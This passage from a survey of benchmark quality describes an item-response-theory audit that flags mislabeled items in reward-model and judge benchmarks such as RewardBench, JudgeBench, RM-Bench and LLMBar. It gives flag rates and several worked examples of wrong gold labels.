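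Land and Bikel cite an audit by Gema and colleagues (2025) that found enough label errors in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, to change the ranking of the models tested on it.

### Audits of judge benchmarks

For judges, the largest audit is Land and Bikel's, from May 2026. It relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. For each item, a curve gives the probability that a model matches the gold label, depending on the model's ability θ:

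P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(k(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and k is the curve's steepness. The weakest models match the label with probability c and the strongest with probability d. On a sound item, even a hard one, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better. A flag therefore means that stronger models are more likely to reject the label.

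| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (without Ties) | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (8.7%) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) |
| Three multiple-choice tests | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) |

Excluding subjective items, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabeled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 91.5%. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit without the statistics, if enough models take part. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flags were correct by the same standard, but this fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

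Land and Bikel also read just over 500 of the most suspicious items themselves, and some of the errors can be traced to their source. One JudgeBench item comes from a textbook problem about how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its curved path. The textbook's answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key became 198.7 when the makers of MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, turned the problem into a question with ten options. JudgeBench inherited that key, and its item pairs an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7. Both are wrong, so a judge that does the calculation correctly has no correct answer to choose.

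In RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, strong models tended to disagree with 112 of 349 labels (32%). GPT-4o sometimes shortened the winning answers too much. For example, in response to a prompt for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the answer labeled better restates the task in one sentence without any code, while the other is a working program. A judge may therefore score low on these pairs partly because it correctly prefers a useful answer, and not only because it is swayed by style.

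One PreciseIF item requires at least ten one-word palindromes of five letters or more. The winning answer lists ten words, but only seven qualify, because "Deed" and "Mom" are too short and "Rottor" is a misspelling. This is therefore a label error even on the strictest reading. One of the losing answers has eight valid palindromes.

Land and Bikel's strongest flags cover 29 Chat-Hard items. Eight are from MT-Bench, which leaves 21 from LLMBar, or about 5% of its 419 items. In one of these, a Neighbor item, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The answer written for the original instruction is labeled the winner, but it suggests little beyond using a smooth surface and compatible material. The other answer recommends glue, a hotter print bed and a wider base for the print, which answers the user's question better.

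Another of the 21 items is a request for a slogan for an environmental charity. Both answers are reasonable, and Land and Bikel call the label subjective. So the 5% includes some underdetermined items, and it leaves out any wrong labels that strong models accept.

Unlike the procedure above, the audit gave the models general rules about answer quality instead of LLMBar's own criterion. It also showed GPT-5.4 which answer the benchmark favoured, along with arguments from models on each side. Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label where "subjective" would have been more accurate. Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2, so the audit is independent for RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench but not entirely for PreciseIF.

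No benchmark built to test criterion-following, including PrincipleBench (Wang et al.) and RABench (Yu et al.), appears to have had a full independent audit, in which outside readers relabel a random sample under the stated criterion. The closest equivalents are the human checks that Pan et al. ran on RubricEval and Wen et al. ran on IF-RewardBench. Both groups found a good deal of disagreement with the gold labels, but neither used it to estimate how many labels are wrong.

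LLMBar would be a manageable place to start. Its 419 items are public, and one reader could relabel them all in about 35 hours, at five minutes each.
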